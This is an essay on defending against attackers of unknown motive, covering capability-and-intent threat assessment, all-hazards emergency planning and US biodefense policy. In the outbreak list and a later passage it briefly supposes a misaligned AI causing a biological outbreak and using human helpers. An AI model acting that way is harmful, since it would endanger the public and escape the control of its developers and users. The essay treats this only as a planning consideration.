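# Defending against a capable adversary whatever its motive, from all-hazards planning to AI biosecurity

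## What it means to defend without knowing the motive

Motive-agnostic defense is protection that works whether or not the defender knows why an attacker attacks. A door lock, for example, works equally well against a burglar and a jealous neighbor. Military planners have long used this idea, often preparing for what an enemy could do rather than what they thought it wanted, and the Pentagon's 2001 defense review made a version of it official policy. Emergency managers, whose field grew out of civil defense, go further and plan for floods, accidents and attacks together. Both approaches are now used in biosecurity, the effort to protect people from dangerous biological agents, whether these spread naturally, by accident or by design. People who work in biosecurity have recently begun to consider AI systems as possible attackers too.

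### An outbreak of unknown cause

Suppose that hospitals in two cities admit patients with the same severe illness, and that no laboratory has yet identified it. The outbreak could have any of six sources:

- nature, often through an animal infection that crosses into people
- an accident at a laboratory that had legitimate reasons to study the agent
- a lone attacker
- an organized group, such as a terrorist network or a violent sect
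- a state
- a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend

Real cases do not always fit a single entry on this list. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to addresses in the United States, killing five people and closing post offices and government buildings. The FBI did not name a principal suspect until 2008. He was a government employee, and the FBI alleged that the anthrax came from a US Army research institute. In *Rethinking Threat* (2011), a doctoral thesis on how intelligence agencies judge danger, Vandepeer takes the case as a sign that it can be hard to separate a private person's attack from a state's materials.

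Much of the work in the first days is the same for all six sources, whether the agent is a bat virus or a weapon. Doctors isolate and treat the sick, nurses put on protective gear, laboratories try to identify the agent, and health officials trace contacts and warn other hospitals.

Other decisions depend on the cause almost from the start. If someone released the agent on purpose, a second release may follow, and police will want to preserve evidence that a hurried clean-up would destroy. If a laboratory leaked it, someone has to find the fault and stop the work there. If an animal carries it, veterinarians have to find the animal. A government that suspects another state must decide whether to accuse it, and one that suspects an AI system must decide whether it can trust the networks it is using to respond. Attribution, which means establishing whether an outbreak was deliberate and who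 caused it, may take years, as it did with the anthrax letters. Doctors can mostly work without it, but police and diplomats have to start from a guess.

### Hazard, adversary, capability, intent, motive

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, with or without someone behind it. An adversary is an agent that acts against the defender, whether a person, group, state or machine. Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents are hazards with no adversary.

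Capability is what an actor can do, given its knowledge, materials, skills and organization. Sherman Kent, a leading American intelligence analyst during the Cold War, complained that his colleagues used the word for three things: a feasible course of action, raw strength, and a talent. A defender mostly needs the first meaning, because a stock of weapons or a clever chemist matters only through the attacks it makes possible.

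Intent is what an actor has decided or is disposed to do, and motive is the reason behind it. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how leaders and intelligence agencies read their adversaries, defines a state's political intention as a plan to keep or change the status quo, and treats the motive for that plan separately. Defenders would see the same tanks whether a government meant to seize their province out of fear or greed.

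A defender can know someone's intent without knowing their motive, and vice versa. An anonymous letter announcing an attack on Friday reveals intent but not motive. Thousands of people may share a grudge, which gives them a motive, but hardly any of them will act on it. Some official definitions mix intent with capability. Australia's domestic security agency, ASIO, defined intent as a subject's desire to cause harm together with its confidence in its capacity to do so.

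### Singer's formula

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer put the working habit of intelligence officers into one line:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

*The origin of threat assessment* (Greenhough, 2016) traces the equation to a paper on Cold War disarmament in which Singer proposed that states hand their weapons over to the United Nations. Governments ignored the proposal but kept the equation. Vandepeer finds the same pairing of capability and intent earlier, in a 1936 book on combat intelligence, a 1947 British assessment of the Soviet Union and a 1950 CIA estimate.

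Singer's equation describes a perception of threat, and both terms on its right-hand side are estimates. Later writers tended to drop the words "perception" and "estimated" and treat the product as the danger itself, which is a much stronger claim.

Because Singer multiplied capability by intent, a zero in either makes the whole threat zero. If he had added them, a heavily armed friend would still look fairly threatening. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence, gave examples in 1998. Britain and France had enough submarine-launched warheads to destroy several dozen American cities, but US warning officers spent no time worrying about it because neither government had any intention of doing so. Betts saw ample reason to fear what Libya and Iran might try with a nuclear weapon, but neither had one yet. Greenhough reads the end of the Cold War in the same way. The perceived threat fell to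 zero when the Soviet Union collapsed because the intent disappeared, even though the capability remained.

A planner who ignores intent in effect sets it to its maximum. In the formula T = C × I, where capability (C) and intent (I) each range from 0 to 1, setting I = 1 makes the threat (T) equal to capability. Since the true value of I can never exceed 1, the planner may overestimate a threat this way but will never underestimate one by misjudging somebody's intentions.

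Treating every adversary's intent as 1 can distort the ranking of threats. Suppose a friendly power has a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.01, while a small hostile group has a capability of 0.1 and an intent of 0.9. (The numbers are invented. Analysts use the formula as a way of thinking and seldom calculate scores.) Multiplying capability by intent gives the power 0.009 and the group 0.09, so the group is ten times the greater threat. With intent fixed at 1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the friendly power appears nine times as threatening as the group. A planner who divided a budget in proportion to these scores would spend nine-tenths of it defending against an attack that will almost certainly never come.

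The wrong ranking does little harm if the defenses that would stop the power also stop the group, but it could be disastrous if each needs its own defenses.

Assuming maximum intent is also different from believing that everyone is hostile, though people easily move from one to the other. Singer observed that each side's leaders read the other side's military capability as evidence of military intent. Their estimate of intent then depends on capability, and a strong neighbor looks hostile because it is strong. Writing in 1978 about American estimates of the Soviet Union, Raymond Garthoff blamed the rule of estimating "only capabilities" for exaggerated forecasts of Soviet forces and for the assumption that military growth meant aggression. A worst-case assumption is therefore a poor basis for deciding whom to accuse, even though it is a reasonable basis for building hospitals.

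In a 2004 chapter on bioterrorism in the United States, Richard Pilch defined threat as vulnerability times capability times intent. He treated vulnerability as given because the country is an open society, and he thought analysts had to assume intent because nobody could determine it accurately. That left only capability to vary, and he closed by asking whether threat simply equals capability.

### From states to people nobody has identified

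Singer was writing about governments. After the attacks of September 2001, agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia applied the same two terms, intentions and capabilities, to terrorists. Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, founded in 2003, based its public threat levels partly on them, and Australia's ASIO did much the same. The official inquiries that followed each major attack also judged the agencies by these terms, so nobody questioned the terms themselves. Vandepeer takes part of his explanation from Glen Segell, who argued that the method is simple to teach and can be kept up despite high staff turnover.

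Vandepeer's main objection is that analysts must know about an actor before they can estimate its capability and intent. This is easy with states, since he counts 195 of them and none is secret. An individual threat, however, could be anyone in the world's population, which he put at 6.9 billion. In 2006 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that her first challenge was to find the dangerous people among some 60 million residents. MI5 and the police were then dealing with more than 1,600 identified individuals. A year later her successor said that there were probably about as many again that MI5 didn't know about.

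Analysts cannot estimate the capability or intent of an attacker they don't know about, and they can easily mistake the lack of an estimate for the lack of a threat. In May 2005 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre lowered Britain's threat level, having assessed that no group had the intent or capability for a mass-casualty attack. On 7 July four men bombed the London transport system, and 56 people died, including the bombers. A second group tried and failed two weeks later. The centre had nevertheless kept the level higher than its own criteria justified, because its analysts were uneasy about the general pattern of activity. Vandepeer takes this as a tacit admission that capability and intent were not enough to assess the threat.

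He also found that the old ways of measuring capability and intent do not work for terrorist groups. Satellites that can count missiles cannot assess the skills of four men with household materials. For a biological weapon, he concluded that an agency might be sure of a group's capability only if it had direct access to the group. Intent is also hard to measure, because members hide it, factions disagree about it, and individuals change their minds. One of the men carrying bombs on 21 July 2005 reportedly dropped his in a bin and walked away.

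Analysts rely on past attacks as proof of both intent and capability, which fails when an attacker does something new. A month before the 2002 Bali bombings killed 202 people, Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation pointed to the lack of attacks on Western interests in the region. Shortly after the bombings, it wrote that they had demonstrated an intent and capability not seen there before.

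The obvious weakness in his evidence is that all three of his cases, the September 2001 attacks, Bali and London, are attacks that succeeded, and any method looks bad if one studies only its failures. He acknowledges that agencies using the same method have stopped other plots, but he does not estimate how often it succeeds. This weakness does not affect the point about unidentified attackers, which does not depend on the method's success rate.

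The critique both helps and complicates motive-agnostic defense. It supports the planner who gives up on guessing strangers' intentions. But Vandepeer rejects the idea that analysts can solve their problem by shifting attention from intent to capability, and a planner who sets I = 1 has done exactly that. The planner still has to assess the capability of people nobody has identified, which means asking what anyone could do rather than what a given actor can do.

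Some writers drew that conclusion after 2001 and proposed starting from the defender's own weak points. Philip Bobbitt, in *The Shield of Achilles*, argued for strategies based on vulnerability because the attacker might be unknown after a mass-casualty attack. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, described the same shift but saw a difficulty with it, because a large industrial country has virtually unlimited possible targets. Vandepeer thinks listing vulnerabilities without considering attackers is as incomplete as listing attackers without considering targets.

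That objection is serious for bombs, but it may be weaker for a disease that spreads between people. Such a disease has to keep passing from person to person wherever it began, so defenders can interrupt it at points the attacker did not choose.

### Three senses of "agnostic"

People who call a defense agnostic may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one often ends up supporting another.

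The most modest claim is that defense can ignore an attacker's motive, which is truer of physical protection than of deterrence. An air filter in a railway station removes the same particles whether the person who released them wanted revenge or the end of the world. The prospect of prison may deter someone who hopes to get rich, but it will do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

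A defender who ignores the attacker's motive still has to consider what kind of agent the attacker is. Kind and motive vary separately, since a state and a loner can have the same motive and two loners can have different ones. Kind matters because it affects what an attacker can do and what others can do to it. States have laboratories and budgets, and other states can punish them. Police can arrest a person. A misaligned AI might have no body to arrest, and might need human helpers for any physical task. The filter in the station still works against such an AI, but background checks on laboratory staff do not, because they cover only people.

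The boldest claim is that defense can ignore whether there is an attacker. This is the premise of all-hazards planning, which builds common functions, such as warning and medical care, for emergencies of any cause. If this were always true, the two other claims would follow, because a defense that worked equally well against nature and every attacker could not depend on who the attacker was or why it struck. But the other two claims do not imply this one, because a defense might work equally well against every human enemy and still be wrong for an earthquake.

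The boldest claim is difficult to sustain against a strategic attacker, an adversary that observes defenses and chooses its attack in response. Such an attacker could read the emergency plan and wait for a holiday weekend, which a natural virus cannot do. So even a long record of success against influenza does not show how well the same system would work against someone who had studied it.

Defending without knowing the attacker's motive is different from defending without knowing the disease agent. A pathogen-agnostic measure, such as cleaner indoor air or good masks, works whatever the agent is. A measure can be agnostic about motive or agent without being agnostic about both. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine is useless against anthrax, but it protects people from smallpox no matter who released the virus. An informer inside a violent sect is useful only against that sect, but may expose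 it before anyone has learned which agent it chose.

### The question for the evidence

Motive matters to some defensive measures and not to others, so the useful question is how much a defender loses by ignoring it. We can answer this by comparing two defenders with the same budget. One estimates as best it can who might attack and why, and fits its defenses to that estimate. The other prepares for anyone with the capability to attack. The loss from ignoring motive is the second defender's expected harm minus the first's.

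The figure can be zero or negative, because the first defender's estimate may be wrong, as Britain's was in May 2005. Defenses designed for the wrong enemy can be worse than defenses designed for no particular enemy. The evidence has to show how much protection a defender loses by leaving motive out, for each kind of measure and attacker.

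## The case for planning against capabilities

Planners who ignore motive mostly do so because they doubt they can learn it in time. Only a few people know a government's plans for war, and they can lie about them. They can also change their minds overnight, or lose office to someone with different plans. Capabilities take longer to change because an adversary has to buy materials, train people and test what it builds. Outsiders can often see some of this work.

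The argument is that a country's intentions can change faster than others can build defenses against it. Suppose a neighbor needs ten years to build a fleet, and coastal defenses against it take six. A defender who starts work when the neighbor starts building will finish four years before the fleet is ready. If the defender instead waits for the neighbor's government to turn hostile, the fleet may already exist by then, leaving the coast undefended for six years. On this view, a neighbor's good intentions are no reason to leave a gap that would take years to close.

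### The Pentagon's 2001 review

The United States made this reasoning official in the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), a statement of strategy dated 30 September. The department had largely finished the report before the attacks of 11 September, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote in the foreword that the attacks confirmed its direction. The attacks did show that an enemy could surprise the country, but Rumsfeld gave no evidence that capability-based planning would have prevented the surprise.

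The planners could not say where military threats would come from, how future wars would unfold or what form an attack on the United States would take. The Soviet Union had collapsed unexpectedly, and new technology had made the forces of great powers obsolescent before. The Department of Defense concluded that it could not know with confidence which nation or group would threaten the country's vital interests decades later, but it thought it could anticipate the means such an enemy might use. It expected more states to acquire long-range missiles, for example, even if nobody could say which of them would be hostile.

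The department therefore wanted to replace its "threat-based" model with one that "focuses more on how an adversary might fight" than on who the adversary is or where the war takes place. It expected this to broaden its view, since plans for large conventional wars in distant places did not cover enemies who relied on surprise, deception and unconventional methods. Planners who began with an enemy's methods would identify the forces they needed against such enemies and see what new technologies, such as remote sensing and long-range precision weapons, could do for their own side. The department also hoped that a lead in key areas would dissuade rivals from competing.

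The word "more" in that quotation matters because the department still considered who and where. It named regions that no hostile power should dominate, including Europe and Northeast Asia, and asked for better intelligence on adversaries' intentions to help deter them.

The other difficulty was money. Rumsfeld wrote that the nation could afford whatever it needed to deter future adversaries, but the strategy chapter warned that resources are always finite and hard choices would follow. Planners who no longer know who the enemy is have more possible attacks to prepare for and need some other way to choose among them.

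### Replacing "who" and "what" with "how"

The review did not explain how to plan this way, and later Pentagon documents adopted the phrase without defining it. Goss (2005) worked out a version for homeland security in *Building a Contingency Menu*. Thomas Goss, a US Army officer who had spent four years on homeland defense plans, thought the two usual methods had failed.

In the traditional method, analysts identify the enemy and describe its forces and most likely course of action, and planners write a plan to counter it. Goss thought this suited an enemy like the North Korean military but not al-Qaeda, because analysts did not know how many cells the group had, how they received their orders or where they meant to strike. He also distrusted attempts to deduce targets from a group's ideology. Outsiders usually know only part of what a group believes, and they tend to attribute the aims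 of the most feared group to all the others.

In the other method, planners imagine a few attacks and work out who would do what in each, as they did for the Salt Lake City Olympics. This requires little knowledge of the enemy, but it produces plans only for the attacks that someone thought to include. In 2002 the Pentagon ran a series of exercises that became known as the Nine Scenarios. The participants could not agree on which attacks were likely, settled on headings as broad as "biological attack", and made little progress because they kept arguing about the scenarios. The Department of Homeland Security later issued standard scenarios for cities to test themselves against, and city planners objected that every city has different infrastructure and weak points.

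Goss proposed asking instead what any attacker could do. He wrote that which group recruited the driver or rented the truck matters little to planners who need to stop a truck bomb. Rumsfeld had made the same point by noting that burglars pick locks and break windows whoever they are.

### From possible attacks to a budget

The procedure starts with the range of conditions a plan has to work in. Paul Davis, a RAND Corporation researcher whose work Goss drew on, wanted defenses that would do reasonably well in many circumstances at an affordable cost. He therefore varied the assumptions about both sides' forces, which older plans had fixed. Planners for a port, for example, might consider attacks that come with anything from a week's warning to none.

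They then list the routes an attack could take, such as sea, air or land, and rank the possible methods on each route by the harm they could do. For the port, the sea route might range from one boat with a bomb to several boats attacking together. Each list needs a minimum and a maximum. For ballistic missiles, Goss set the minimum above zero because a missile might go off by accident or North Korea might miscalculate. He set the maximum below the combined arsenals of the eight foreign powers he named, which included Britain and France.

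Planners turn each method on the list into a small test scenario. An attacker has to plan, prepare, travel and strike, and the planners act out these stages to see where someone could intervene and which functions they need. Against a single boat, Goss suggested harbor patrols to detect it, barriers in the water to keep it away from ships, and armed guards with a reaction force behind them. The planners also have to work out how much warning each measure would need.

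Planners find gaps by comparing the functions they need with the ones they have. Some gaps are legal or organizational, as when guards have no authority to use force or two agencies have not agreed on who is in command. Goss gave planners three ways to deal with a gap: strengthen the defense, weaken the attacker or accept the risk.

Finally, they add up the costs, counting shared items only once. In an invented example, stopping one boat takes a $10 million patrol and a $4 million barrier, while stopping several boats takes the same patrol and a $6 million reaction force. Separately, the two plans would cost $30 million, but together they cost $20 million because the port needs only one patrol. Senior officials then choose a point on each list. They pay for defenses against everything up to that point, and for anything worse they keep a plan but set aside no resources.

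Intent still affects the budget under this procedure, even though the list of possible attacks doesn't depend on who the attacker is. Goss's maximum for missiles makes sense only given the judgment Betts described, that Britain and France have no intention of attacking. Goss also had analysts use what they knew about particular groups to mark the most likely method on each list, and officials would see that mark when they decided how much to spend.

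His article also gave no evidence that the method works better than the ones it replaces. Its examples were illustrations, and it described no plan that had faced a real attack. He conceded that defenders cannot tell from a list of methods where or when the attack will come. They still need specific intelligence for that.

### Whether states can know each other's intentions

A planner loses more by ignoring an adversary's intentions when more can be learned about them. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much can be learned, though they have argued mainly about great powers.

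Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, takes the most pessimistic position. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he argues that a great power can never be confident that another has peaceful intentions. Even in a democracy, only a few people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they want to keep those plans secret. Indirect evidence does not help much. Scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination, and a state that wants only security may still decide to get it by destroying its rivals. Weapons are not conclusive evidence either, since governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

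States also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may act peacefully until it is ready, while a peaceful state may act tough to deter aggressors. Even if a state could read a rival's present intentions, Rosato wrote, it could not know its future ones, because leaders and circumstances change. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, extends the argument to periods when rivals supposedly trusted each other, such as Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906. He found acute uncertainty in all of them.

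Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen disputed Rosato's view in *Correspondence* (2015). Glaser had already argued in *Rational Theory of International Politics* that a state's strategy should depend partly on what it knows about its adversary's motives, whether greed or fear. A state can learn something about those motives from costly signals, which are actions that an aggressive state would be less willing to take than a peaceful one. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2003) sets out conditions under which two trustworthy states can use such signals to reassure each other.

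Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how a signal carries information. Suppose a government thinks a rival equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and the rival then cuts its army in half. Suppose also that a peaceful state would do this with probability 0.5 and an aggressive one with probability 0.05. (Again, the numbers are invented.) The probability that the rival is peaceful becomes

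(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.91

If an aggressive state would make the same cut just as often, the probability stays at 0.5 and the government has learned nothing.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why rising powers are a hard case for this reasoning. A rising state with hostile aims benefits from cooperating while it is weak, because early aggression would provoke stronger states into stopping its rise. A rising state's good behavior is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later. In the early 2000s China had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing order, but some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way.

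Peaceful states may also avoid sending signals that would show they are peaceful. Disarming can expose a state to attack by others, so even a state with no hostile intentions toward its neighbor may refuse. Showing a willingness to fight is often less risky. A leader who makes a public threat and means to carry it out loses nothing by making it, whereas a bluffer risks humiliation. Yoder concludes that states can show resolve more easily than good intentions, though he does not think reassurance is impossible. Attackers who want to stay unnoticed have no reason to send either kind of signal, so neither helps much against them.

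Some optimists argue that many weak clues can add up to a reliable judgment. Rosato disputes this in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his book. Five independent clues, each one and a half times as likely to come from a peaceful rival as from an aggressive one, would raise the probability that the rival is peaceful from 0.5 to 0.88. But a rival hiding its aims might fake all five, and together they would then be little stronger evidence than one.

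Part of the disagreement is about how much certainty a state needs. Rosato asks whether it can be confident, and a probability of 0.91 still leaves one chance in eleven that the rival is aggressive. Few governments would disarm on those odds, but a government might well change its budget. In the example, the signal cuts the probability of aggression from 0.5 to 0.09, and a planner who assumes maximum hostile intent ignores that information.

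Ignoring motive can also create enemies. Glaser wrote in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the standard answer to a greedy state is to deter it, but that an insecure state calls for more care because of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. He wrote in GW Research (2011) that the dilemma becomes severe when preparing to defend looks just like preparing to attack. Rosato accepts that this happens. He expects powers unsure of each other's intentions to arm against each other and perhaps go to war, which he calls tragic. His argument explains why states plan against capabilities, but it doesn't show that they are better off for it. The risk of creating enemies should be much lower with hospital beds and masks, which threaten nobody.

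### What leaders and intelligence services used

Yarhi-Milo studied what governments do with the evidence they have. Her cases were British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to see when people changed their minds about the adversary and what reasons they gave.

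Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain and other British officials gave weight to what Hitler told them in private, and Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of the Soviet Union. Leaders also reacted to dramatic events but disagreed about what those events meant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan transformed Carter's beliefs, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, continued to see them as expansionist despite Gorbachev's concessions.

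Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. The British chiefs of staff repeatedly judged what Germany intended by how far it had rearmed. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. American intelligence later did much the same. *US Decision Makers' Perceptions of Soviet Intentions*, a chapter from Yarhi-Milo's book, reports that most of the national estimates of 1977 to 1980 dealt with current and projected Soviet forces, and that political intentions played little part.

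Yarhi-Milo did not test whether any of these judgments were correct, so her cases cannot show which kind of evidence is better. They do give the pessimists some support, since experienced officials drew opposite conclusions from the same events. *Price of Peace* (2020), a study of how people react to costly signals, also gives them some support. It found that the signals drove opinions further apart, because the people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds. Yoder and Haynes note in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) that there is still little empirical work on reassurance between states.

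The British forecast is less direct evidence against capability-based planning than it may seem, because the chiefs of staff used Germany's capabilities to predict Hitler's decisions. A strict capability planner refuses to make that inference and would have prepared for what the German army could do in 1939, whether or not it was fully ready.

The American estimates had a different fault. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast which weapons the Soviet Union would build, and then treated the forecast as evidence of those intentions. They could have avoided the second step, but the first is harder to avoid because what a state builds depends partly on what it wants. Anyone planning decades ahead, as the Pentagon was in 2001, has to forecast weapons that do not exist yet.

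Garthoff studied hidden assumptions of this kind, and in a 1978 article he listed ten common fallacies in estimating Soviet intentions. In *Assessing the Adversary* (1991), he called intentions the fundamental question in one government's assessment of another, and pointed out that a government has partly answered it as soon as it calls the other an adversary. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, analysts spent virtually all of their effort on Soviet capabilities. They more often assumed Soviet intentions than argued for them, and sometimes assumed the worst. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), which applied Garthoff's list to terrorists, warns that measures designed for the worst case may fail or do harm when the real threat is smaller.

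The military doctrine behind these estimates was less extreme than the practice. The CIA had taken much of its early method from the armed forces, as Smith recounted in *Notes on "Capabilities" in National Intelligence*. Defenders of that method wrote in the CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* that an intelligence officer should give the commander a list of enemy capabilities and, where the evidence allowed, the relative probability that the enemy would use each one. Goss's lists, which mark the most likely attack, follow nearly the same rule.

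### What the argument assumes

The case for planning against capabilities depends on capabilities being limited, slow to change and easier to observe than intent. These assumptions were reasonable for the armies that military planners had in mind, but they hold less well for other attackers.

Yarhi-Milo cites the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who explained that a state can hardly hide a large army because its forces live in identifiable garrisons and have to exercise from time to time. A few people with ordinary equipment are harder to observe because they have no garrison. For AI systems, even the developers may be unsure what a model can do. Goss's question about what any attacker could do avoids part of this problem, but the answer will be less precise and will include many attacks that no actual group can carry out.

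Slow change helps a defender only if the defense can be ready sooner than the attack. If the neighbor in the earlier example could build its fleet in four years, a defender who needed six would be two years late even if it spotted the first ship immediately. This is a concern because, as the Pentagon's planners wrote, new technology can make existing forces obsolescent. A slower defender has to start building before there is anything to observe, and so has to pay for protection against capabilities that may never appear.

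Planning against capabilities depends on those capabilities having limits. Physics and the small number of states with long-range missiles limit the possible missile attacks. Terrorists, as Jenkins saw, have almost unlimited targets, but they have far fewer methods of attack, so Goss could still make his lists. If an attacker could do almost anything, every list would include catastrophes and wouldn't help officials divide their money. They would have to go back to asking which attacks someone was likely to want.

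## The case for one set of preparations for every kind of outbreak

Emergency managers plan for what a disaster does to people, so they don't need a long list of possible attacks. An earthquake and a bomb both leave injured people who need treatment and families who need to know where to go. People need far fewer kinds of help after a disaster than there are ways to cause one, so a city that can provide this help is partly ready even for an attack nobody has thought of.

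### From civil defense to all hazards

*The Challenges of Emergency Management Planning in 2005* (Haddow, 2006) traces the American emergency management profession to the 1950s, when the government set up civil defense programs against a Soviet nuclear attack. A separate 1950 law let the president send federal help after disasters such as storms and floods, but no single agency coordinated it. In 1977 the state governors asked for one office to handle both natural and man-made disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). President Jimmy Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 and put it in charge of civil defense as well as other emergencies.

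People soon argued about what "all hazards" included. Carter declared federal emergencies over toxic waste at Love Canal, New York, in 1978 and over the arrival of Cuban refugees in Florida in 1980. Both decisions were controversial because it was unclear whether disaster law covered events caused by people.

FEMA was also slow to act on its broad mandate. Haddow, its deputy chief of staff under President Bill Clinton, wrote that in the 1980s it worked almost exclusively on preparing for nuclear attack and keeping the government running through one. It then failed to help the states enough after Hurricane Hugo and the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989, and again after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. FEMA waited until after these failures to put more money into natural hazards and draw up the Federal Response Plan, which coordinated 27 federal agencies and the Red Cross.

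### Building each function once

No city has the money to plan for every hazard, and nobody could foresee them all. Many emergency managers nonetheless take "all hazards" to mean planning for everything, according to Government Technology, a magazine for public officials.

Planners begin with a risk analysis, in which they consider every hazard they can think of and decide which risks deserve money. Under the *Principles of Emergency Management* (2007), a statement from IAEM, the emergency managers' professional association, they need only "consider and take into account" all hazards. They then build the functions that most disasters require, such as warning, communication, evacuation, command and medical surge (treating many more patients than usual). FEMA's reason for this, quoted in Gregory's *Reassessing the Effectiveness of All-Hazards Planning in Emergency Management* (2015), is that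 the causes of emergencies vary greatly but many of the effects do not.

These functions go into a basic plan, and annexes add what each hazard requires. The annex for a chemical spill might explain how to wash contaminated patients before they enter a hospital, while the annex for an epidemic might cover isolation rooms. An annex can also warn against a common function. The epidemic annex, for example, might warn against evacuation, which saves lives in a flood but may spread an infection.

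American responders use the Incident Command System, which sets standard job descriptions, common names for equipment and a single chain of command. This lets firefighters and doctors who have never met work together whatever the cause of the emergency. One weakness, Gregory pointed out, is that everything depends on one commander, who may know a lot about storms but very little about attacks.

A checklist from Israel, where hospitals follow an all-hazards policy, gives a rough idea of how much preparation different emergencies have in common. Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, scored hospitals on 490 items. Of these, 239 applied to every kind of emergency, 67 only to mass-casualty events such as bombings, 78 only to toxic chemicals and 106 only to biological events. Three separate checklists would need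 306, 317 and 345 items, or 968 in all, so combining them cuts the total almost in half. The saving in money could be larger or smaller, because some items, such as an isolation ward, cost much more than others, such as a new page in a manual.

### What outbreaks have in common

This method suits disease less well than it suits storms or bombs. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2004) explained that a biological agent can spread for some time before anyone notices it, that there may be no "scene" for emergency crews to go to, and that contagion can carry the harm far from where it began. The committee concluded that biological events need at least some preparations of their own, run by people with public health training.

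Deliberate and natural outbreaks share these features, which set disease apart from other disasters. Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks all require the tasks the committee assigned to health agencies, such as surveillance, laboratory work, mass vaccination and quarantine. Preparing for every kind of outbreak is therefore a more modest aim than preparing for every kind of disaster, and probably an easier one.

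The committee found mostly organizational obstacles. Health agencies had little tradition of disaster exercises, except where they had a special reason to hold them, such as a nearby nuclear plant or frequent hurricanes. Several federal programs also paid for exercises that tested many of the same abilities. Some states pooled the money for one large exercise, while others ran separate ones.

### The National Biodefense Strategy

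In 2018, the federal government released the first National Biodefense Strategy, which covered natural, deliberate and accidental threats in one plan, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration unveils biodefense strategy*. President Donald Trump's announcement, the White House's *Statement on the National Biodefense Strategy* (2018), cited lessons from the 2001 anthrax attacks, the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic.

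President Joe Biden replaced it in October 2022 with a version that drew on the experience of COVID-19. HSToday's *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies* lists containing outbreaks, making laboratories safer and stopping bioterrorism among the new strategy's aims. In an accompanying memorandum, Biden told departments to prioritize biodefense in their budgets and practice responding to biological incidents.

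The 2022 strategy also set deadlines. The government wanted a test within 12 hours of a new pathogen's discovery, a vaccine within 100 days and enough doses for the whole US population within 130. For treatments, it allowed 90 days to repurpose an existing drug and 180 to develop a new one. The United States authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, more than three times as long as the 100-day target.

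The deadlines are the same whether the pathogen came from a bat or a weapons program, but they do depend on which pathogen it is, because scientists need to identify it before they can design a test or a vaccine. Until then, doctors and nurses have to rely on measures such as masks and isolation.

### US policy in late 2026

By September 2026 Trump's second administration had not updated the 2022 strategy. *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, an article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, urged it to do so. The article partly praised the administration's decision to move pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, where other biodefense officials already worked. In principle this brings work on natural and deliberate threats closer together, but few people were left to do it. Biden's White House had employed as many as 30 people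 on biological security. Under Trump, at times nobody there worked on it full-time, former officials said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

The administration has also turned against the all-hazards approach in general. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, states that the approach "has reached the limit of its utility". It objects mainly that all-hazards policies suit isolated emergencies better than the disruption of whole systems, and that they leave the federal government paying even for routine incidents. It calls for "risk-informed" decisions, a national register of risks and more responsibility for the states. It has a section on public health but names no pandemic or biological threat.

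Part of this disagreement is about wording, since all-hazards planners have always begun with a risk analysis. The strategy's stated goal, that no "adversary or hazard" should be able to hold the country at risk, covers as many causes as the all-hazards approach it rejects. But the change could affect biosecurity. Under the strategy, planners should use "realistic assessments" and avoid "speculative" scenarios, and an attack that has never happened is hard to assess realistically. To add one to the register, somebody would have to estimate how likely an attacker is to try it, and so would have to consider intent again.

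FEMA has also narrowed its definition of emergency management. In late September, the agency's head redefined it as coordinating emergency services to save lives, protect property and keep essential operations running (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). The professional association's older definition included making communities less vulnerable. If FEMA takes the new wording literally, work done before a disaster is likely to suffer most.

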